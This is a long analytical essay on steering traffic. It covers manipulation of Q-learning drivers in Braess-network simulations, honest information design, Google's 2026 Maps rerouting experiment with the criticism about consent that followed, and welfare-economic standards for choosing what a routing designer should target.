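At the even split, any one player would still save about 0.5 by crossing, so the learners stay only because their tables contain false estimates. This agrees with the theorem about correlated equilibria, which rules out such an outcome for players with accurate beliefs. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that signals can't steer no-regret learners either. Koessler and colleagues extend their theorem to such learners when there are very many small players.

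An owner who wanted the fastest trips would therefore disconnect the signal. A learner with a single row would soon discover by exploring that crossing is quick, and would keep crossing as long as the recommender still steered the others. If every owner disconnected the signal, the recommender would have no learners left to influence.

However, the false beliefs that the recommender gives all the players on this network leave each of them better off than at equilibrium. The same method could hurt some players on other networks. To minimize average latency on the two roads that take 1.5 and x, a recommender would have to keep a quarter of the players on the slow road by making the fast one look slower than 1.5, although it takes 0.75.

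A target stated as route shares also doesn't specify who takes the slow road. A recommender would get the same reward for rotating the slow trips as for giving them to the same people every day. The algorithm would probably give them to the same people, because it sends learners to routes that already have favourable estimates in their tables and then strengthens those estimates. The learners who are easiest to mislead about the fast road would lose the most time.

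Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that the method could be used for goals other than reducing latency. For instance, a recommender could hold 99 players close to the even split and let one paying customer cross every day. A single crosser barely changes the average latency, so anyone who monitored only the average would hardly notice. The authors also consider the darker possibility that, in their main result, more signals help because they confuse the learners and make them easier to manipulate.

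### Advice that users have learned not to follow

When each signal names a route, Carissimo and colleagues define a recommendation in their appendix as aligned if the named route has the learner's highest estimate in the row for that signal. Otherwise it is misaligned, meaning that the learner has learned not to follow it. A misaligned recommendation is manipulative if the recommender knows it is misaligned and sends it anyway. The recommender in their experiments knows every learner's table, so all its misaligned recommendations are manipulative by this definition. Some learners have no aligned row, so this recommender cannot advise them without manipulation.

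Carissimo and colleagues compared their usual algorithm with a restricted version that sends aligned recommendations whenever it can. Each simulation had 100 learners, three signals and 10,000 rounds. When the learners began with tables that favoured following the recommendations, the usual algorithm had the lowest latency but poor alignment, while the restricted version had the best alignment but high latency. They interpret alignment as a measure of trust, and conclude that gains for the group can reduce trust.

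The trade-off did not hold when the learners began with tables that favoured disobeying and the exploration rate was above 0.08. In that case, the restricted version had the lowest latency of all and better alignment than the usual algorithm. An unrestricted recommender could have sent the same signals, so the usual algorithm must have fallen some way short of the best policy. Part of the measured trade-off may therefore come from the particular rules of thumb used. Restricting a perfect recommender's signals could never improve its results, but how much it would worsen them is unknown.

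The two-route network has no trade-off. If the recommender starts by telling everyone to go up, the learners end up doing the opposite of every later recommendation. If it starts by telling everyone to go down, they still go up because of the tie, but only their estimates under the signal "down" change, and from then on they follow every recommendation. The traffic and latency are the same in both cases.

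This example also shows that alignment is a doubtful measure of trustworthiness. In the first version, the learners disobey every time, but their beliefs about the two routes do them no harm, since both routes take 1.5 units of time. On the full Braess network, a learner that hears "up" and goes up counts as following aligned advice, although crossing would save it about half a unit of time. Alignment measures whether learners follow advice, not whether the advice serves them. It also can't be used to assess the most effective recommender, because most of that recommender's 93 signals don't name a route.

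### Signals that keep beliefs accurate

The other approach uses real uncertainty about the roads. Information design studies what an informed party should reveal to others who will act on it in their own interest. The recipients know the designer's policy for what to reveal and draw the right conclusions from what they hear, so the designer can withhold facts but can't make them believe something false. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025; first presented in 2017) showed that a suitable policy can reduce congestion and raise welfare when road conditions are uncertain.

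Suppose there are two roads, and the delay on each is the share of players using it. Every day an accident adds 1 to the delay on one road, and each road is equally likely to be hit. The average delay is lowest, at 0.875, when three quarters of the players take the clear road, with a delay of 0.75, and a quarter take the road with the accident, with a delay of 1.25.

If the planner announces where the accident is, everyone takes the clear road and the delay is 1. If the planner says nothing, the players split evenly and the average delay is again 1. A vague announcement does no better, because when everyone believes that the second road is blocked with probability q, a share q takes the first road and the expected delay is 1 on both.

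Private recommendations do better. Each day the planner picks three quarters of the players at random and tells them to take the clear road, and tells the rest to take the blocked one. A player told to take the first road can infer only that it is clear with probability 0.75. Obeying then takes 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.875 on average, while disobeying takes 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 1.125, so everyone obeys and the traffic is optimal every day.

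Because public signals are known to be inefficient, Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, study private recommendations that players have no incentive to disobey. For two parallel roads with linear delays, they give conditions under which these recommendations achieve the optimum, and observe that uncertainty makes the planner's task easier. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis also find that private recommendations can produce the efficient outcome when road conditions are uncertain enough, and they consider drivers who learn from what they observed on earlier trips.

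A planner who keeps beliefs accurate can steer players only where following the advice is good for them on average. In the example, if the accident were on the second road on more than three days in four, a player told to take that road would do better to disobey, and the planner could no longer achieve the optimum. The Braess network has no uncertainty to help the planner. Crossing is never slower than the other routes, whatever the traffic, so the planner has no information to withhold that would make anyone go up or down.

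It can also assign the slow trips more fairly. In the accident example, every player has the same one-in-four chance of getting the blocked road each day. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) calls such signals fair because each user has the same chance of receiving each message.

The fairness in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* applies to players' chances, so some still travel longer than others on any single day.

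Obeying the recommendations might not be the only equilibrium, since players could also settle on another way of interpreting them. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) shows that the planner can secure the intended outcome at every equilibrium if the potential is strictly convex in every state of the roads, as it is in the accident example.

A Q-learner with one row per signal would learn to follow this planner's recommendations without an explanation of the policy. In the row for "take the first road", its estimates would settle around −0.875 for the first road and −1.125 for the second if its learning rate were low enough to average out the daily variation. Exploration would confirm these estimates, whereas on the Braess network it exposes the false ones. The planner would need to know the state of the roads and how delay rises with traffic, but not the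 learners' tables.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, examine how far a sender can go beyond such honest policies. Their sender faces a single learner that treats each signal as a separate context, much as the Q-learners do. If the learner has average regret δ, a sender who keeps to a fixed policy can come within about √δ of the best result a sender could get by committing to a policy when the receiver always responds optimally.

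Whether the sender can exceed the benchmark depends on the learner. A learner has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Lin and Chen prove that, against such a learner, the sender can exceed the benchmark by at most about the learner's average swap regret, even if the sender knows the algorithm and keeps changing its policy. But a sender who varies its policy over time can sometimes exceed the benchmark significantly against mean-based learners, which mostly take the action with the best average record so far.

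The Q-learners that Carissimo and colleagues steer resemble mean-based learners, although they give more weight to recent trips. This resemblance fits the finding that the recommender has to vary its signals. It also means that whoever builds a learner can choose a better learning rule to limit how far others can manipulate it.

Accurate recommendations have a weakness too, because some players may have another source of information. If a share w of the players in the accident example can see which road is clear, they take it every day. The planner can still achieve the optimum by sending a larger share of the others to the blocked road, as long as w is at most one half. The informed players then always have a latency of 0.75. When exactly half are informed, the rest average 1, the same as if nobody knew which road was blocked.

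## What happened when a navigation service steered real drivers?

The recommender in the Braess simulations needed access to every estimate in every learner's table. A real navigation service needs much less information, because many drivers take the first route it lists. In 2026, a team at Google Research published a test of choosing that route partly to benefit other drivers.

The team published "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions" in *Nature Cities* in June. In *The power of collaboration*, two of the engineers involved, Arora and Kreidieh (2026), present it as the first large real-world study of how navigation platforms can improve traffic.

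### A toll that nobody paid

The experiment ran for six months in ten large US cities, including Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago and Atlanta. In each city, the researchers selected about 100 stretches of road with a history of congestion. On control days, Google Maps ranked routes as usual. On treatment days, it penalized every route that used one of these stretches, as if the stretch were slower than it was.

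Suppose the app adds a one-minute penalty to routes that include a targeted stretch of road. If a driver's quickest route takes 20 minutes and includes the stretch, while another takes 20.5 minutes and avoids it, the app compares 21 with 20.5 and recommends the second route. If the second route took 25 minutes, the app would still recommend the first. In practice, the alternatives also had to use similar types of road. The penalties changed the recommendation for under 2 per cent of the trips that Google observed.

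The penalty affects the choice of route in the same way as a marginal-cost toll, but the driver loses only time, not money. Drivers didn't know that the penalty existed, so they couldn't decide whether the faster road was worth it, as they could with a toll whose price they knew.

The bridge and freeway example shows why rerouting a few drivers can be worthwhile. Suppose a trip takes 1 unit of time on either the full bridge or the freeway. If a planner moves 2 per cent of the drivers from the bridge to the freeway, their trips still take 1, everyone else's take 0.98, and the average falls by almost 2 per cent. The first drivers to leave a crowded road lose very little time because the alternative is nearly as fast. Later ones lose more because the road they leave has become faster. Google's experiment therefore tested the part of the possible improvement in which rerouted drivers lose the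 least time.

The gain also depends on other roads having spare capacity. If the second road were just as crowded and slowed just as much with each added car, moving drivers to it would add about as much delay there as it removed from the first.

Earlier models differed on how much routing drivers for the social good would help. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, combined the road networks of five cities with morning travel patterns estimated from mobile phone data. They found that a central router could save drivers significant time overall even if it gave only moderate weight to the social good. But *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a model of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics in which selfish and altruistic routing did about equally well. Drivers' usual routes took up to 7 per cent longer than either.

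### Why the researchers switched whole cities

Developers usually test a change to an app by giving it to some users at random and comparing them with the rest. On a shared road, this comparison can get the direction of the effect wrong. In the bridge example, rerouting slows nobody down and makes trips faster for 98 per cent of drivers. But the rerouted drivers have a travel time of 1 and the others 0.98, so rerouting seems to make trips slower. The comparison is misleading because the drivers in the control group receive the benefit.

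Li, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion*, study the same problem among customers waiting for a service. One customer's treatment affects how long others wait, so an analysis that ignores this interference may be biased. A common solution is a switchback experiment, which turns the change on and off for the whole system. Google alternated between treatment and control days across each city so that it could compare whole days of traffic.

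Because the penalty switched on and off from day to day, drivers had little opportunity to adjust their habits to a lasting change in traffic. A driver who discovered a good alternative route on a treatment day might also have used it on a control day, which would make the measured effect too small. The results are therefore best read as the immediate effect of changing the advice.

### Faster roads, and probably faster trips

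The table shows the main results and the standard each one relates to. The speeds and fuel figures for all ten cities come from Arora and Kreidieh. The other figures come from press reports: RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026) and Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes SFGate at length.

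| Measure | Change | Standard it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on targeted stretches, ten cities | about +2% | average latency, on chosen roads |
| Speed on targeted stretches, Los Angeles | +4.6% | average latency, on chosen roads |
| Speed on targeted stretches, Atlanta | +3.3% | average latency, on chosen roads |
| Speed on all affected roads | about +0.35% | average latency, more broadly |
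| Speed on all affected roads at peak times | about +0.5% | average latency, more broadly |
| Travel time | −0.7% | average latency, for an unstated set of trips |
| Rerouted drivers' time, compared with the fastest route | about +30 seconds | individual best response |
| Fuel consumption rate on targeted stretches | −0.5% to −1.0% | drivers' costs and harm to outsiders |

Google rerouted 2 per cent of all observed trips, but traffic on a targeted stretch may have fallen by more or less than that, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 2 per cent gain in speed.

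The 0.35 per cent figure is the better measure of the effect on traffic as a whole, because the affected roads include those that received the extra cars. If Google had only moved the jams, overall speeds on these roads would not have risen. Arora and Kreidieh acknowledge that this estimate is less precise than the one for the targeted stretches, but it is still positive, particularly at peak times.

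Even so, higher speeds don't guarantee shorter travel times. A driver who covers 10 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour arrives in 20 minutes. An 11-kilometre detour at 32 kilometres an hour takes over half a minute longer. To show a net gain, the researchers would need to compare travel times over all trips, including the rerouted ones.

The press reports give a 0.7 per cent fall in travel time but don't say which trips it covers. It most likely covers whole trips that would normally pass through a targeted stretch. The figure is too small to be the fall in time spent on the targeted stretches themselves, since a 2 per cent increase in speed would cut that time by about 2 per cent. It is also too large to match a 0.35 per cent increase in speed on all affected roads. RedState also reports an average saving of 0.25 per cent of a trip, without saying which trips.

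A rough calculation suggests that drivers saved time overall, but the published summaries establish a net gain only for speeds on the roads that the experiment affected. If 2 per cent of drivers each lose 30 seconds, the loss averages 0.6 seconds over all trips, or 0.05 per cent of a 20-minute trip. A saving of 0.25 per cent, if it applies to all trips, would average 3 seconds, which is five times the loss. There would therefore be a net gain even if the researchers hadn't already subtracted the loss from that figure.

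### The drivers who took the longer way

According to unwire.hk, the app moved some drivers in San Francisco from Highway 101 to Interstate 280, and those who stayed on 101 saved about 30 seconds or more. Whether the rerouted drivers lost time depends on what their extra 30 seconds is compared with. If they took 30 seconds longer than the drivers still on 101, they lost nothing compared with an ordinary day, because 101 would have been about 30 seconds slower without the rerouting. The same was true of the drivers on the freeway in the example. But if they took 30 seconds longer than the trip on 101 took before the rerouting, they did lose time. iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* says only that rerouted drivers sometimes needed some extra time.

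The 30-second average also doesn't show how much the worst-off drivers lost. Some may have lost several minutes, but the published summaries don't give the range of losses or how often the app rerouted the same person. The researchers chose the targeted stretches in advance and applied the penalty to every trip that met them, so the burden probably fell repeatedly on the same commuters. About 65 of the roughly 130 weekdays in six months were treatment days. A commuter who lost 30 seconds on one trip each treatment day would lose about 33 minutes in all, a small but unequally shared loss.

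The results also don't measure total welfare, because they weight 30 seconds equally for every driver. The app could ask drivers whether they were in a hurry and exempt those who were, but the experiment selected trips only by route.

### What outsiders gained

For people who weren't driving, the main reported benefit is lower emissions. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the change could save thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year. Press reports give a lower figure, about 1,000 tons, which unwire.hk compares to the annual emissions of 200 cars. As iCulture points out, this is an estimate of what a lasting programme might save. It assumes the same trips would continue, so any additional driving would reduce the savings.

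The summaries don't report noise, accidents or the effects on people living beside the roads that gained traffic. Arora and Kreidieh show that in Atlanta, traffic fell on the central highway and rose by smaller amounts on many other roads, mostly around the edge of the region. Speeds on those roads held up, but residents had more cars passing their homes.

People have long complained that navigation apps send traffic down side streets. In 2018, ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* described Waze sending drivers off a highway in Fremont, California, onto residential streets and past a high school as students were leaving. According to RedState, Los Angeles had to make the steep, narrow Baxter Street one-way after apps turned it into a shortcut. These problems arose because the apps found the quickest route for each driver. The same penalty method could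 instead keep cars off residential streets if the designer chose to penalise those streets.

As a safeguard, the researchers chose alternative routes with similar types of road. This makes a detour from a highway through a neighbourhood less likely, and in the two best-documented examples, in San Francisco and Atlanta, drivers were moved from one highway to another. But a count of traffic on residential streets would be stronger evidence than this rule that drivers weren't diverted through neighbourhoods.

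According to unwire.hk, Ricardo Olea, a traffic engineer for San Francisco, objected more broadly that the real way to reduce pollution, congestion and delay is to have fewer vehicles on the road. He said the city therefore gives priority to public transport, walking, cycling, remote work and shared rides. His objection is compatible with rerouting the cars that remain, but it means a city could regard faster car trips as a minor goal, or even as a setback if they drew passengers away from buses.

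### Would the gain last?

Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the paper, raised the problem of induced demand. He told SFGate that if rerouting worked too well, more people would start driving and traffic would return to its earlier level. He said the team therefore "only operated at the margin", making improvements too small for people to notice and respond to.

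This answer depends on how people perceive delay, because small savings last only if people fail to notice them. In the earlier example of a single road whose users can stay at home, new trips would take back about a third of the saving if the road became 1 per cent faster at every level of traffic, compared with a fifth when its capacity doubled. It is plausible that drivers wouldn't notice the savings here, since RedState reports that a commute varies from day to day by 40 times the average saving. But the alternating days couldn't test this, and a permanent programme would give people longer to respond.

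Port also treats induced demand as a question of fairness in *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster. If new drivers use up the improvement, those who took the longer route have been made fools of, because their sacrifice has made room for more cars without making the other drivers faster.

### Consent, and who may check the results

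The sharpest criticism was about consent. Drivers expect a navigation app to give advice that serves them, and a partisan opinion piece in RedState objects that Google treated their commutes as a resource to redistribute. The objection doesn't depend on RedState's politics. According to Slashdot, Google declined to comment when SFGate asked whether it had informed the rerouted drivers or the city authorities.

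According to unwire.hk, the researchers reply that drivers remained free to ignore the suggested route or use another app. That freedom is limited when drivers don't know that the ranking has changed. Port adds, in the researchers' favor, that people who follow an app have already handed most of their small decisions to it. But they do so for a purpose, and an app that quietly starts serving a different purpose is no longer making those decisions on the terms they accepted.

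By the definition Carissimo and colleagues use, a driver who trusts Google Maps and takes the longer route is following aligned advice. The definition doesn't account for critics' objection that the driver trusted the app to put the fastest route first.

RedState also complains that outsiders can't check the results. Google released the statistical code but kept the trip data confidential, and every author works or has worked for Google Research. RedState overstates the problem when it says that no outside party reviewed the measurements, since its own article notes that *Nature Cities* had the paper peer-reviewed. Still, reviewers who can't see the data can't repeat the analysis. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wasn't involved, considered the result a good illustration of a long-standing idea. He said that removing a few vehicles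 from a road close to a serious jam makes a noticeable difference. His support makes the direction of the effect more credible, but he didn't independently measure its size.

City governments have a separate claim to be consulted. They know things that travel times don't show, and a navigation company that steers traffic by speed alone chooses one of a city's several goals for it. RedState describes another Google project, Green Light, which suggests new timings for traffic lights. Engineers in Manchester ignored most of its suggestions, and Seattle reversed at least one change that had made things worse. The suggestions didn't account for bus routes or a nearby school. Aleksandar Stevanovic, who studies traffic control at the University of Pittsburgh, noted that "in one hour, you can have five different goals".

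Bayen argued in 2018 that apps should have to cooperate with government traffic agencies. A California bill, AB 2015, takes a first step toward that. The bill, introduced by Buffy Wicks, who represents part of the East Bay, would require the state's transportation agency to work with local governments on a study of how navigation apps affect highways and local roads, including how they shift congestion and affect infrastructure, safety and emergency response. A report would be due by 1 January 2028. The bill would not restrict what apps may recommend. By 11 September 2026, the legislature had passed it and it was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision.

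### Would drivers follow such advice if they knew?

Google's experiment doesn't show how many drivers would knowingly accept slightly slower routes, because drivers weren't told that their routes were slower. The measured gains are effects of the changed recommendations, including those that drivers ignored, so they don't show how many drivers complied.

The laboratory experiment in *Route vs. Segment* had large groups of people choose routes through a congestible network and compared their choices with equilibrium predictions. It did not test whether people would accept a sacrifice, which would require telling participants the fastest route and asking them to take a slower one for the benefit of others.

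Drivers would find it hard to detect the sacrifice from experience alone. Suppose a 20-minute trip typically varies by 10 per cent, or two minutes, as RedState's figures imply. A learner comparing two routes that differ by 30 seconds would need roughly 130 trips on each to be reasonably sure which was faster. Small detours could therefore persist despite ordinary learning much more easily than the false estimates in the Braess simulations, where crossing saves a third of the trip and a single exploratory trip can reveal the saving. An app that displays the travel times of alternative routes would make the difference obvious.

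Competition between apps could limit larger detours. Arora and Kreidieh emphasise that people who don't use the app also benefit from less congested roads. This helps the city but puts the company at a disadvantage, since its own users take the longer routes while a rival's users get the faster roads. Few drivers would switch apps over a 30-second detour, but many might if a more ambitious programme added five minutes, leaving the service with fewer drivers to steer.

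## Which standard should a steering designer target?

Google's engineers tried to speed up traffic on roads they had selected in advance. They could instead have tried to shorten the longest commutes or speed up the most valuable trips. Engineers can't choose among these goals from traffic data alone, because people who agree on every measured delay can still disagree about which outcome is better.

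### Six candidates

Average latency is a practical target because a designer can calculate it from traffic counts and travel times. It also counts a lost minute equally for every traveler. If the same people always travel and value time equally, lowering average latency raises total welfare.

A designer who shares Braess's doubts about imposing long drives to lower the mean would minimise the latency of the worst off.

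Total welfare is the broadest standard, since it includes the value people get from their trips and the harm those trips do to residents. Users' surplus is deliberately narrower. A driver who pays a toll and gets nothing back is poorer by that amount, so a designer working for drivers has no reason to treat the toll as a mere transfer.

A more cautious designer could require that steering make some players better off than at equilibrium and none worse off. This avoids judging whether one player's gain outweighs another's loss. Lastly, a designer could accept only stable outcomes, in which no player can gain by deviating alone, and pick the best of those. A stable outcome can last even if players understand the game perfectly.

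The table applies these standards to the Braess network at full traffic, the two roads with travel times 1.5 and x, and the single road whose users can stay at home. Each player controls a very small share of the traffic, and in the last two rows the designer can't use payments.

| Standard | Braess network | Two roads: share on the road that takes x | One road: share who travel |
|---|---|---|---|
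| Average latency | even split | 0.75 | none |
| Latency of the worst off | even split | 1 | none |
| Total welfare | even split | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Users' surplus, tolls without refunds | even split | 1, no toll | 2/3, no toll |
| Nobody worse off than at equilibrium, on a single day | even split | 1 | 2/3 |
| Best stable outcome | everyone crosses | 1 | 2/3 |

On the Braess network, several arrangements make everyone faster than at equilibrium, and the even split gives the largest gain that all players can share. The even split is also best by every social standard, so simulations on this network at full traffic can show whether a steering method works, but not which social standard it should target.

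The standards lead to different choices on the other two networks. On the two roads, any toll that moves someone to the slow road leaves every player with a total cost of 1.5, so users who get no refund do best with no toll. On the single road, stopping all travel is optimal under both latency standards. A designer could avoid this by counting each abandoned trip as a loss, but that is a step towards total welfare.

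In all three cases, targeting the best stable outcome is the same as doing nothing, because each game has only one equilibrium. Stability matters more as a standard when a game has several equilibria. In the three-player game of Koutsoupias and Christodoulou, every player has a latency of 5 at one equilibrium and 2 at another, and a designer can reasonably aim for the second. Tolls also change which outcomes are stable. For example, a toll of 0.5 on the connecting link makes the even split an equilibrium of the Braess network. It therefore seems better to treat stability as a condition that a target must meet, given the designer's tools, than as the target itself.

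### Gains that could cover the losses

Moving a quarter of the players to the slow road speeds up the rest, who together save more time than the moved players lose. Economists argued in the 1930s about whether anyone can call such a change an improvement. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* describes how Roy Harrod raised the question using the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. He argued that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' losses only if everyone affected was treated as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins held that economists had no justification for treating them that way.

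Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they didn't need to. By his test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. He treated whether the gainers should actually compensate the losers as a separate, political question.

Hicks (1939) adopted Kaldor's approach in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He compared judging an economy to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could replace them all with one of their own, which Hicks considered the way of the prophet and the social reformer. They could also combine the readings, but would then need weights, and equal weights are "just one possible system of weights like the rest". Hicks preferred to look for changes that benefit some people without harming others. He called an arrangement an optimum if no permitted reorganisation could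 make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

By this reasoning, a designer who targets average latency makes a value judgement by weighting every player's minutes equally. But Hicks's own definition doesn't select a single target. As he acknowledged, it allows indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. On the two roads, without payments, every split that puts any players on the second, slower road is an optimum in his sense, because moving any of them to the fast road would slow the players already there.

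The two-destination example of Su and colleagues illustrates the difference between possible and actual compensation. Of the 9 units of travellers, 0.5 go to the first destination at equilibrium, and 2 do when total welfare is highest. The marginal costs in the example imply a delay of 6x + 33 on the route to the first destination and 4x on the route to the second, where x is the traffic on that route.

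| Cost of a trip, after any refund | Equilibrium | Welfare optimum, by assignment | Welfare optimum, by prices with equal refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First destination | 36 | 45 | 32.6 |
| Second destination | 34 | 28 | 31.6 |

If a planner assigns people, average latency falls from about 34.1 to 31.8, but the longest trip takes a quarter longer. The 7 units of travellers who still go to the second destination gain 6 each, 42 in total. The other 2 units lose about 18.8 in total, even counting the value some of them get from a destination they prefer. The change easily passes Kaldor's test, even though it leaves more than a fifth of the travellers worse off.

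The marginal-cost prices are 12 for the first destination and 28 for the second. They raise 220, enough for an equal refund of about 24.4 per unit of travellers. With this refund, everyone does better than at equilibrium, including those who change destination, so the planner doesn't have to find out who would have lost. This result depends on the numbers in the example and on everyone valuing a unit of delay equally, so it won't hold on every network. But it shows that sharing the revenue equally can be enough to compensate those who would have lost.

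*Kaldor on Welfare* (Graaff, 1989) concludes that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. A designer whose scheme passes the test has shown that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but not that they have done so. Cost-benefit studies most commonly use this hypothetical compensation, according to *The Use of the Measures of Economic Surplus in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Platts, 1978).

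A change can also pass the test and then, once it has happened, undoing it can pass too. This is known as the Scitovsky paradox. It is possible because a change can alter prices and incomes, and with them how much people would pay for what they gain or lose. Platts observed that analysts considered the paradox in theory but seldom in practice. Interfluidity's blog series *Welfare economics* argues that such reversals are not rare and can arise in basic decisions about what an economy should produce.

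The paradox doesn't arise in the simple congestion games here because each player assigns a fixed monetary value to a unit of delay, however rich or poor the scheme makes them. The total of gains and losses therefore ranks all outcomes consistently. A small toll in a real city probably comes close to meeting this condition, but a toll large enough to change where people can afford to live might not.

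The case for actually compensating the people who lose seems stronger for road tolls than it was for the repeal of the Corn Laws, because a designer who charges tolls already has the money to do it. The same commuters may also lose every working day, so they can't expect later changes to make up for their losses.

### Adding up harm or protecting the worst off

When compensation isn't possible, a designer has to weigh some people's delays against others'. John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding up utilities. In 1955, he proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both rank risky prospects by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. He also suggested judging an arrangement as if one had an equal chance of being anyone in it. On the two roads, a person in that position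 would expect a latency of 0.9375 at the average-latency optimum and 1 at equilibrium, and so would choose the optimum if only expected latency mattered.

John Rawls rejected that kind of gamble in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it. He argued that they would accept social and economic inequalities only if these worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Someone who applied this principle directly to the two roads would leave everyone at equilibrium, where no trip takes more than 1.

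That application is questionable, though. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and people's lifetime prospects. A driver on the slow road today may be wealthy, and may be on the fast road tomorrow. A rule closer to his concern would depend on whether steering repeatedly delays people who are already badly off. Michailidis and colleagues' measure of source disparity comes closer to this than the slowest trip does. They base it on the urban planning idea that where people live determines which opportunities they can reach, and they require that no origin be systematically disadvantaged. Their measure still needs information about income or health, since a difference between two equally comfortable suburbs matters less.

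Harsanyi's argument also doesn't directly justify average latency as the standard, because he added up utilities rather than minutes. A 30-minute delay can do more than ten times the harm of a 3-minute delay if it makes someone miss a train or lose a job. The next table shows how the best split of traffic between the two roads changes when harm grows faster than delay.

| Harm grows in proportion to | Share on the road that takes x | Share on the slow road |
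|---|---|---|
| latency | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| latency squared | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| latency cubed | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| the fourth power of latency | 1 | 0 |

If harm grows with the fourth power of delay, a designer who adds up harm chooses the same outcome as one who protects the worst off. Their disagreement is therefore partly about a factual question, how much worse one long delay is than several short ones, which surveys and records of missed appointments could help to answer. The rest is about whether a small benefit to many people can ever justify a serious loss to one.

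Any such sum also requires comparing different people's gains and losses, which Hicks thought there was no unambiguous way to do. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends these comparisons on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds. He draws on Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If such increments counted equally for everyone, they would be a common unit. Navigation apps don't measure anything like this, so a designer who claims to maximise the sum of utilities is guessing how delay affects people.

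### What a designer can measure

A standard is of little use if the designer can't measure whether steering helps meet it, and protecting the worst-off travelers can require more surveillance than lowering average latency. Average latency is the easiest to check because it requires only traffic counts and delays on each road. Measuring the slowest trip requires data on complete journeys, and checking whether the same people always take the slow trips requires following individuals over weeks.

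Total welfare is even harder to measure, because it depends partly on people who have stopped travelling. A designer can only roughly infer the value of their trips from how demand responds to tolls. Measuring users' surplus requires the same information and a record of who receives the revenue. To confirm that nobody is worse off, the designer would have to estimate how long each person's trip would have taken without steering. Google's experiment estimated the effect of steering for whole cities, which is much easier than estimating it for each driver.

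Improving coordination also has what Carissimo and colleagues, in the steering paper, call a "Cost of Control". It covers the difficulty of finding a solution, the effort of implementing it and its side effects. A designer should subtract this from the expected gain under any standard. On road networks like Anaheim's, where tolls cut simulated travel time by about 2 per cent at most, it could cancel most of the benefit.

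### Does the learning period count?

Many results about learners describe only their final behavior. In a simulation of the Amsterdam metro, however, learners became efficient only after a long inefficient period. Michailidis and colleagues argue that such periods matter in practice because commuters keep adapting and seldom find the best strategy immediately.

Carissimo and colleagues define the recommender's goal as a discounted sum over all rounds, which gives early rounds more weight than later ones. But Huang and colleagues count only the final outcome and the payments. The two goals can lead to different policies for the same learners.

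Suppose one policy on the Braess network leaves average latency at 2 for 2,000 rounds and then holds it at 1.5, while another holds it at 1.6 from the start. The first policy is better if only the end state counts, but its average over time doesn't catch up until round 10,000. For someone who commutes 250 days a year, the slow period would last eight years, and the first policy would take forty years to catch up. Many of the people who commuted during the slow period would have retired or moved away by then.

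A designer should therefore count the learning period unless it is short compared with how long the roads, drivers and policy are likely to stay the same. Averaging over the whole period is not enough to protect the worst-off drivers, because slow learners can bear most of the harm while they adapt.

### Will drivers stay once they understand?

Drivers who find out that a service has sent them along the slow road can ignore its advice or switch to another service. *Fighting for Routes* (2023) examines how switching affects what navigation services can achieve.

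In its model, each of several route planners controls part of the traffic and minimises the total travel time of its own users. Suppose one road has a travel time of 1 and the other has a travel time of x, the share of all drivers using it. A single planner that controls every driver sends half of them to each road, for an average travel time of 0.75. Two planners of equal size each send two thirds of their users to the second road, which raises the average to about 0.78. The average is about 0.81 with three planners and approaches the equilibrium value of 1 with very many. It rises because each planner ignores the delay its users cause to other planners' users, just as a single driver ignores the delay they cause to other drivers.

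*Fighting for Routes* also simulates one, two or three reinforcement-learning planners on a Braess network. Total travel times came close to the predicted values, although the study averaged each setup over only three runs.

When drivers can choose their planner, they prefer the smaller one. If one planner has a fifth of the drivers, it sends them all to the congestible road, where the trip takes 0.6. The larger planner minimizes its users' average time by sending half of them to each road, which gives an average of 0.8. The larger planner's users have a reason to switch until the two planners are the same size. *Fighting for Routes* finds that, for a given number of planners, free choice leads to the highest total travel time. New planners could raise it further by starting small and offering faster trips, though the model doesn't include them.

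A single voluntary scheme has a similar problem. On the roads that take 1.5 and x, suppose some drivers join a scheme that minimises its members' average latency by rotating who takes the slow road, while the others drive selfishly. If half the drivers or fewer join, the scheme does best by sending nobody to the slow road, so it changes nothing. If three quarters join, the average latency is about 0.98 for members and 0.875 for non-members. Both groups do better than at equilibrium, but each member would do even better by leaving. So a target that everyone would endorse as a group can still fail if joining is voluntary.

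### Who may choose the target?

Braess left the choice of standard to traffic planners. A public authority has the strongest claim to choose when steering affects people who don't drive. It can weigh bus routes, noise and school crossings against faster trips, and residents can vote out the people responsible. It can also charge tolls and return the revenue, and because its rules bind every driver, it doesn't lose users to a smaller rival.

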